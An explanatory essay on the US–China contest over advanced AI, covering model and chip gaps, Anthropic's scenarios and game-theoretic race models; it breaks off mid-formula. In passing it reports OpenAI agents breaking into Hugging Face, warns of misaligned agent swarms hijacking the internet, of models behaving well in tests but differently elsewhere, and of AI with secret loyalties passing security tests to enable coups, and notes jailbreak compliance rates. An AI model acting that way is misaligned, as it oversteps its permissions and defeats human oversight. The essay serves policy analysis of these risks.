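# How the prospect of an authoritarian state leading in advanced AI changes what developers and governments do

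## The contest over advanced AI between the United States and China

Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and both governments see AI as a source of economic and military power. Many people in Washington and the American AI industry conclude from this that the United States cannot slow down, because China would take the lead. That conclusion affects decisions about safety, from how long a company tests a model before release to which laws Congress passes or drops. How much it should affect them depends first on who the competitors are, what they need and how far apart they are.

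People who make the argument often name a type of government instead of a country. In an essay on where the two countries might stand in 2028, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, wrote, "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." The worry is what authoritarian rulers would do with a very powerful tool when no free election, independent court or free press could remove or restrain them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) draws the same line when it refers to AI in "the free world". Authoritarian states also include Russia and the Gulf monarchies that are paying for large data centres, and a democracy whose leader escaped those checks would become one. But China is the only authoritarian state whose companies train models near the highest level of ability, and Anthropic's essay soon turns from regimes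 in general to the Chinese Communist Party.

### Developers, governments and chip makers

A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains models that are among the most capable at the time. The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI (the GPT models) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also train large models. Their main Chinese rivals are Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM).

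Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, whereas the best American models are available only as a paid service. This split is fairly recent. In the timeline of key open-weight models that Lambert (2026) drew up for a Harvard lecture, in *Open Language Models*, every entry before May 2024 comes from Meta or the French company Mistral, and every entry from February to August 2026 is Chinese. The Chinese firms are also much smaller. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in Beijing in 2019, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre.

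The US government's strongest tool in the contest is its export controls, which legally limit sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It also tests Chinese models through CAISI, often alongside Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In China, the Communist Party sets industrial priorities. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that the country's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both attack and defence.

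Neither country makes advanced chips alone. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips in California, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, with memory largely from South Korea. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment. These allies matter because China can get around American export controls by buying from any ally that declines to match them. China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, whose Ascend chips are less powerful and in shorter supply.

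### What training a frontier model takes

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model gets better at predicting an enormous body of text and other data. The developer then trains it further on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where software can score the answers. Training requires compute, or processing power, which is measured in chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Developers also need compute to test new ideas and serve customers, so a shortage limits all three activities.

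A large AI data centre holds tens of thousands of interconnected chips, which need uninterrupted electricity to run and more to cool them, according to *The Weakest Link* by Americans for Responsible Innovation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated from past growth that the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Few firms can pay for this. Brookings reports that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

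The two countries differ less in their access to data than in their access to chips, since much of the data comes from the public internet. A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, which can give a rival some of the stronger model's ability when it could not have afforded to produce that model itself. Skilled researchers, the remaining ingredient, tend to go where the chips are. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), a piece for the Hoover Institution, Dan Wang observes that American labs attract many Chinese researchers with higher salaries and access to far more compute.

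### How large the lead is

The gaps between the United States and China in AI models, chips and use differ in size and do not move together, though people speak of a single American lead.

The usual way to measure how far one model trails another is to find the day a leading model first reached the follower's score on a set of tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on December 3 with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, a lag of about three months, and its successor, Fable 5.2, had since raised the top score to 368. The lag depends on the date of measurement. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

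Strictly, this compares open models with closed ones, but it also roughly measures China against America because the best open-weight model is Chinese (the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind). Raschka also warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, and nobody outside the companies knows which side is holding back more progress.

Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models had trailed by four months on average since January. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April tests. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, spoke in October of a gap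 of about six months. Wang wrote in November of a gap of six to nine months.

Much of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune for them, so the shortest estimates probably understate the gap.

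Two tests of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, produced very different results in July 2026. It beat the best American models at designing web pages and other user interfaces, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government test of how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

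Governments worry more about hacking than about web design, and in hacking open-weight models lag by more than Raschka's three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on an October measurement, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute's newest result, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), matches a Chinese model from October with an Anthropic model from June, and the institute judges that the gap has broadly held.

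The gap in chips is far greater. Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the computing power of AI chips delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same work, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is higher by number of chips, at 18%, because many of its chips are weak. These shares are consistent with Wang's figure of a sevenfold American advantage, while *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a tenfold figure.

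China's total AI compute is uncertain, partly because some of its chips are smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. On the median estimate, China had about two million H100-equivalents in all, while Google alone has around five million by Epoch AI's count. Domestic production is not closing the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

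The chip gap can be expressed as time. Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a sevenfold gap equals about twenty months of growth. Chinese models are plainly less than twenty months behind, so Chinese developers must be getting more from each chip, borrowing from the leaders through distillation and published research, renting compute abroad, or doing all of these. A wider gap in chips therefore need not produce an equally wide gap in models.

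The gap in use is the hardest to measure, and China may not be behind in it. A country that uses last year's model widely could get more from AI than one that limits this year's model to a few customers. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing on things other than frontier capability, partly because they lack chips and partly because Beijing wants them to. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the survey found favorable results for China's AI in the physical economy. Lower prices also help China. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes a Mozilla executive who said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

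China is three to nine months behind in frontier models and much further behind in chips. No authoritarian state leads at the frontier today, but developers and governments are responding to the prospect that one might. A gap of a few months would be little reason for alarm if AI progressed like most technologies.

### Why a few months might matter

Part of the alarm comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, so that progress speeds up. This has begun in a modest form. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now produce most of the code at the big AI developers, though four years earlier they could barely write one coherent line. If two countries are six months apart, and AI doubles the pace of research once it reaches a certain level of ability, the leader gets the speed-up first. By the time the follower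 reaches that level six months later, the leader has done another year's worth of work at the old pace. The gap in ability has doubled, although the follower is still six months behind on the calendar. Further speed-ups would keep widening the gap. A shortage of chips could limit this effect, because new ideas have to be tested in experiments, and faster thinking does not double the supply of chips needed to run them. A follower who can copy or steal the leader's results would also keep up better than in this example. Much of the case for racing depends on how strong the effect will be, which is unsettled.

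The other worry is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people can no longer stop them. This risk exists whichever country wins. Developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by rewarding behaviour in training and then testing the result, and a capable system may behave well in the tests but differently elsewhere. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Mok (2026) objects in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that such numbers are personal guesses over arbitrary periods. That objection is fair, but it does not make the risk small.

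People who fear a rival's runaway lead want to reach self-improving AI first, while those who fear losing control want more time before anyone reaches it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* tries to address both fears by proposing to extend the American lead, which would give more time to manage the risks. This works only if the leader uses that time to work on safety.

### How the argument grew

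Talk of an AI race began before today's advanced systems existed. In July 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That September, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that the United States was unprepared for the competition.

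In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the policy partly to a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would gain irreversible dominance.

In early 2025, DeepSeek cast doubt on the idea that chip controls would keep China far behind. It had released two strong models, V3 and R1, for anyone to download, and its free chatbot topped the app store rankings. Some Americans called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. That April, Tim Fist testified to Congress that people had used DeepSeek's app over 800 million times in March, still far fewer than ChatGPT's 5 billion.

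On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were racing to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI abilities grow without halting development. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support the same day. Within the week *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, accepted that a slowdown was possible if Washington made a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

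## What an authoritarian state could do with a lead in AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues for pacing, but says American companies could slow down only by as much as they lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because whoever got ahead could "militarily dominate democracies". The education writer Stefan Bauschard quotes that passage in *The Race to What?* (2026). He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. Several steps lie between having a better model and having power over another country, and each could fail.

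### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most extreme version of this fear in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Its holder could then form a singleton, his word for a world order with one decision-maker at the top. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

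There is no clear historical test of whether a state could use a technological lead to rule the world. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group discussion of the book *Superintelligence*, one member suggested that the United States could have done so after 1945 by using its first atomic bombs on Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so the destruction of a few more cities would not have defeated it.

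Countries often fail to impose their will on much weaker opponents. Mateusz notes in *Counter considerations on AI arms races* that the United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was far more powerful than its opponents. His point is about a country that wants to impose its will without doing more harm than it considers morally acceptable. An authoritarian government might accept more harm, though the Soviet Union fought brutally in Afghanistan and failed there too.

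### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's two scenarios

People who favour racing rarely use Bostrom's term, but Mateusz argues that they have the same thing in mind. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the fear. It describes "a country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. If one country's military owned such a system and no other country had an equivalent, Amodei writes, the others would be like mice at war with humans. Because such a government could also use the system for repression at home, he sees a risk of a global totalitarian dictatorship, though he does not forecast one. The scenario assumes that one side has such a system and the other has none, which is a much larger difference than a few months between similar models.

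Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match their 2028 abilities until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set rules for AI. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster and sells them more cheaply, and its military hackers have gained access to infrastructure in most countries.

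Anthropic's paper assumes that AI able to transform the economy will exist by 2028 and that compute decides who builds it. It also assumes that the political system of the country that builds the best AI will shape the rules for everyone, and that a large American lead would make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety. It gives little evidence for these last two assumptions. The internet is evidence against the first of them, since China censors it even though Americans built the early version.

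The introduction to Anthropic's paper mentions China "even overtaking America", but in the bad scenario China's models are still a few months behind, roughly where they are today, and the harm comes from wide use and low prices. The paper is therefore mainly an argument against near-parity. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors weak. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI, compares the company's confidence on this subject to religious belief.

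### Hacking and codebreaking

Anthropic gives the example of its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026 that can find flaws in software and chain them into an attack by itself. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built the model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

Hacking with AI gives an attacker lasting power only if it finds flaws faster than defenders repair them, stays hidden, and still has working access when it wants to do damage. The same models help defenders. With Mythos Preview, the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Not every organisation can move that fast, and in August more than 100 companies warned hospitals, water plants and others that they had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Chinese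 models have recently trailed the leading models in hacking by about four to seven months. If China led instead, it might have a head start of similar length, which is long enough to gain access to many networks but too short to keep control of them once defenders had equal tools.

Codebreaking could give a less visible advantage. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods.

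A government that discovered how to break an encryption method could keep the discovery secret. If the attack were practical, the government could read intercepted messages for as long as its targets trusted the method, including messages it had recorded years earlier. The first government to find such an attack would gain something even if a rival were only months behind.

The statement does not show that anyone can do this today. The companies name no algorithm, do not say how much compute an attack would take, and see no immediate threat to the public. The US government's warnings three days earlier were hard to reconcile with each other. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, while one of them, the National Security Agency, wrote separately of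 "a significant threat". Nobody has said publicly whether China has made similar discoveries.

A lasting monopoly is less likely because two competing companies made discoveries of this kind within months, and a replacement for the weak cryptography already exists. The newer US "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rest on different mathematics, and both companies plan to finish moving to them by mid-2027. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), argued in July that AI codebreaking had come at the best possible time because the world was already replacing its old algorithms. Replacing them does not protect messages that someone has already intercepted.

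### Weapons and war

In his essay, Amodei imagines AI directing millions or even billions of armed drones, and an AI strategist he calls a "virtual Bismarck". The Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new capability of this kind in weeks.

That is plausible for software that runs on machines an army already owns, but less so for new drones. Bauschard objects that someone must find the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move everything to the battlefield, and a higher test score does none of this. His point is sound, but it is less reassuring about China than about most countries, because if industry is the bottleneck, a country with more of it can do more with the same model. JPMorgan Chase describes China's strategy as a bet on adoption, scale and building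 AI into physical systems.

Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle. Amodei suggests that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. He claims only that nobody can be sure these methods would fail. An attacker would need to be nearly certain of success, since a single surviving submarine could destroy many of its cities. It also could not rehearse the attack, so its leaders would have to risk the country on an AI system's untested plan. A lead of a few months is unlikely to give them that confidence.

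But nuclear deterrence does little against spying, propaganda or economic pressure. Amodei suggests that one country could use these to take control of another without any clear moment when a nuclear threat would make sense.

### Repression at home

Rulers have always depended on people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei and Anthropic argue that AI could remove this limit on their power. A system that read a whole country's messages could list everyone who disagreed with the government and detect opposition before it organised. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications.

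To go further, a state needs capable models, enough chips to run them on a whole population's data, and AI that reliably follows orders, but it does not need to be ahead of other states. Amodei accepts that rival powers of equal strength could each repress their own people. So an American lead can delay this kind of repression but cannot prevent it, unless a shortage of chips keeps China from running the models widely.

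A government's repression of its own citizens is also weak evidence that it plans to conquer other countries. Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of Beijing's repression. People elsewhere would be affected mainly if Beijing sold the tools it uses to other autocrats, which Anthropic says Beijing already does.

### Economic dominance

In Anthropic's bad scenario, Huawei and Alibaba data centres run cheap Chinese models for a large and growing part of the world economy, which gives Beijing influence over the countries that rely on them. That influence would become control only if customers could not leave. A government that rents computing from a Chinese company risks spying and a sudden cut-off. Running a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines would protect it from such a cut-off, although the model could still contain hidden flaws or political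 bias. Countries would become more dependent if Chinese developers kept their best models private, which Anthropic thinks they are starting to do.

This route depends more on price and reliability than on having the best model. A country could win most of the world's customers even if its best model ranked second.

### A lead that compounds

Rivals can erode all of these advantages over time. The argument for a permanent advantage depends on recursive self-improvement, which could let the leader keep extending its lead. In the 2014 reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised the world. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional if progress were slower.

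KatjaGrace's group also discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Budgets have grown since then. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend an average of about $160 billion each in 2026, and by the same calculation a team with that budget would need to become about 60 times more productive. A state would need an even smaller increase, because it starts with an army and a national economy.

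The lead keeps growing only if AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down, and if that gain outweighs any shortage of chips and any copying by rivals. In early 2025, Mateusz doubted that anyone knew the conditions or limits of AI speeding up its own development. Amodei now writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build AI.

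Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute produces better algorithms and then a durable lead. If so, China is badly placed to build such a lead, because it has only a fraction of America's chips. Even if a Chinese developer's models caught up, it would still have far less compute for experiments. American developers could also copy a leading Chinese developer, much as Chinese developers now learn from American models. China could plausibly lead for a short time, but to lead permanently it would probably have to close the gap in chips as well.

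### Bauschard's critique and the best reply

Bauschard argues that a lead in AI matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, as it would if China could launch cyberattacks that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from. He also asks what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts, because one country can have the best model while the other has more robots or better cyber defences, and the best model in September may be second in October.

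The best reply is that a government cannot wait to measure such an advantage before acting. Codebreaking might stay secret for years, and Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI can defend against hostile drones, hacking and propaganda. A country that fell far behind might discover this too late to catch up. This is a good argument for staying roughly level, and Bauschard agrees that America should keep pace, but it does not show that America needs to be one or two years ahead. Anthropic also wants a large lead because it believes a close contest would discourage caution on both sides.

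Bauschard also sees a contradiction between Amodei's warning that AI could escape human control and his assumption that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. This objection is weaker, because Amodei treats the two as separate possibilities. Chinese developers might lose control of their AI, and if they kept control, the party could use it to dominate others. But both risks also apply to American AI.

### The same power in a democracy

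Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. Democracies have courts, elections and laws against turning the army on citizens. But these protections depend partly on abuses of power requiring many people to cooperate, and AI could remove that requirement.

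Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into military robots, which could pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few officials or executives could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them for planning, persuasion and hacking to take power.

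An authoritarian ruler with a lead in AI is more likely to abuse it, because the checks on such a ruler are already gone. But the United States is far more likely to have the lead. Extending that lead makes Chinese domination less likely, but it increases the power that an American president or company could seize. Safeguards against such a seizure can also conflict with racing China. Forethought recommends outside audits and sharing frontier systems among several parties, whereas fear of Chinese spies is a reason to give fewer people access. The cryptographic discoveries are a small example of restricted access. The Rupture Brief observes that only two companies and the officials they consult now know the flaws.

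Amodei proposes that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic rivals, and he rules out mass surveillance and propaganda at home. This limit is sensible, but people other than those who control the AI need to enforce it.

### AI that no one controls

To dominate others with AI, a state needs systems that are both very powerful and obedient, but power alone is enough for a catastrophic loss of control. Mateusz makes the related point that an AI system might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to reliably shift the balance of power between countries in anyone's favour. An AI system may also be less restrained than a government. Governments hesitate to gamble everything on a chance of ruling the world, but according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that many of the reasons for human caution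 would not apply to an artificial system.

In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American, and a developer's nationality matters to this danger only if it affects how careful the developer is. Anthropic argues that it does, since only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It adds that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Those compliance rates measure how easily people can misuse a model, not how well its developer can control it.

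Extinction is also more final than a worldwide dictatorship, which could last for generations but which people would survive and might eventually overthrow. This is a reason to accept some added risk of an authoritarian lead if slowing down makes a loss of control much less likely. Slowing down is the worse choice if a loss of control is already very unlikely, or if the only effect is that a less careful developer builds advanced AI first.

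## Why the fear of losing leads racers to take more risk

How much danger a developer will accept depends partly on how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this idea into a small mathematical model, which other researchers have since extended. In the model, teams can make a disaster likely even when all of them want to avoid it.

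### The basic model

Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

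Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team thinks a rival's safe win is than its own. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can get past it only by cutting its own safety to just below s minus the lead. The follower would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − lead. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. So the follower has no reason to cut corners as long as

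s − lead ≤ (1 − e) × s, which rearranges to s ≤ lead / e.

As long as the leader keeps winning, its payoff rises with s, so it picks the highest safety level that the follower won't undercut. That level is s = lead / e, or full safety if the lead is bigger than e, which matches Armstrong and colleagues' result.

A lead of 0.2 means that the follower would have to give up a fifth of all possible precautions to draw level with a fully careful leader. Suppose the lead and the technology stay the same and only e, the fear of losing, changes. With e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. With e = 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

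Both teams would do better if they took every precaution. With e = 0.4, the race gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.5 and the follower 0.3. With full precautions, the leader would still win and the payoffs would be 1 and 0.6, so the follower would double its payoff even though it lost. But if the leader took every precaution, the follower could cut its own safety to just under 0.8, win, and raise its expected payoff from 0.6 to nearly 0.8.

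The percentages are not forecasts, because teams in the model can trade safety for speed at a fixed rate, and nobody knows how to convert a lead of three or six months into the model's units.

### What rivals know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens if teams know less about each other. They drew each team's capability at random from a range starting at zero. In a wide range, skill usually decides the race, and in a narrow one, cutting corners does. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

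| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, capability from 0 to 0.6 | 40% | 73% | 60% |

A race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead gains less from taking risks. If teams already know their own capability, also knowing their rival's can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on the case. Teams that know both cut corners when they are closely matched, while teams that know only their own capability cut corners when they are weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too.

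More teams usually raise the risk, because the top two tend to be closer in capability. Extra teams can reduce it if teams know only their own capability and the range of capabilities is wide, because the winner is then more likely to be strong. When e = 1, capability ranges from 0 to 0.6 and every team's capability is public, the average lead is 0.2 for two teams and 0.1 for five, so the risk rises from 80% to 90%. Removing one of the five teams lowers it only to 88%. By this reasoning, removing China from the race would do little for safety if several American companies stayed close together, unless they feared one another's victories much less.

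In the basic model, the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A better score raises the chance of winning by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 65% of the time when decisiveness is 6 and 99% of the time when it is 50. Risk generally grows with decisiveness, because cutting corners is more likely to change the result. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high (above 6 in the paper's main example).

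Whether the AI race will be decisive depends heavily on whether recursive self-improvement would give the leader a permanent lead. If it would, developers have a strong temptation to skip tests. So if the people who say the race will be decisive are right, it will also be at its most dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of information with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping the United States would give up. But the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to work on an atomic bomb, later said he would have done nothing had he known Germany would fail to build one. These cases show that a mistaken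 fear of being behind can drive a race. They are weaker evidence for the model's more detailed results, since the researchers picked them to illustrate it.

A race can be more dangerous when one state is behind than when the two are level, although the basic model suggests that close races are the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time in which each state can deploy a technology now or wait until it understands the risks better. A laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits unless it catches up. But a capable laggard that dreads the leader's victory may deploy a technology it barely understands, because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, the risk to both states can fall. A policy that keeps a rival behind without putting it out of the race may therefore increase the danger.

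They also found that safety research can raise the total risk, because states that were holding back may decide to use a dangerous technology once it becomes somewhat safer. This happens less when enmity is high, because hostile states are already using the riskiest version and any improvement helps.

### When racing beats stopping

So far the teams have only chosen how carefully to race. A government or company can also ask whether to race at all. In the simplest case, a developer that races is sure to win, and one that stops hands victory to its rival. Let d be the chance that its own AI causes a disaster and r the chance that the rival's AI does. Racing is then worth 1 − d and stopping is worth (1 − e)(1 − r), so racing pays when

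1 − d > (1 − e)(1 − r), which rearranges to d < r + e(1 − r).

A developer will therefore accept the rival's level of risk, r, plus its own enmity, e, times the chance that the rival would have succeeded safely. If r is 30% and e is 0.5, the developer does better by racing until its own risk reaches 65%. With e = 0.1, the limit is 37%. With e = 0, the developer doesn't care who wins, so it races only if its own risk is lower than the rival's. With e = 1, it races at any risk short of certain disaster.

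How much risk racers take depends almost entirely on whether they see a rival's win as nearly as bad as a disaster. The parameter e measures how bad a rival's win seems to them. Someone with e = 0.5 thinks a safe Chinese victory is no better than a coin toss between a safe American victory and disaster. If "disaster" means that everyone dies, that is an extreme view, though someone who expects a permanent worldwide dictatorship might hold it. Someone with e = 0.1 would accept at most a 10% chance of disaster to turn a safe Chinese victory into an American one.

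Katzke and Futerman (2024) recall in *The Manhattan Trap* that the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind with the first atomic test. His view implies a very low e, even towards Nazi Germany. They contrast it with the view of a state that cares only about its own survival and so counts Chinese domination and human extinction as equally bad. Suppose this state sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the state holds back. The state will build, because it sees building as the smaller risk.

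The state should instead wait if it thinks Chinese domination is only a tenth as bad as extinction. If a Chinese project again has a 30% chance of disaster, the expected loss from waiting is 20% × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 7.4% of the loss from extinction, compared with 10% from building.

The simple formula also leaves out some things that weaken the case for racing. A racer may make the world more dangerous and still lose. Its racing may push the rival to cut more corners, which raises r. The formula also assumes that the rival will continue whatever the racer does, which is the assumption most worth questioning.

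### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

If the rival might stop too, the situation can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, which some researchers call a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Neither side can then rely on the other's promise to stop unless someone can punish cheating. In a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but can catch a stag only together, each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. Both sides can then keep a promise to stop as long as each is confident that the other is keeping it.

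Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out where the boundary lies in a model for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates still has some chance x of coming first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

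(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

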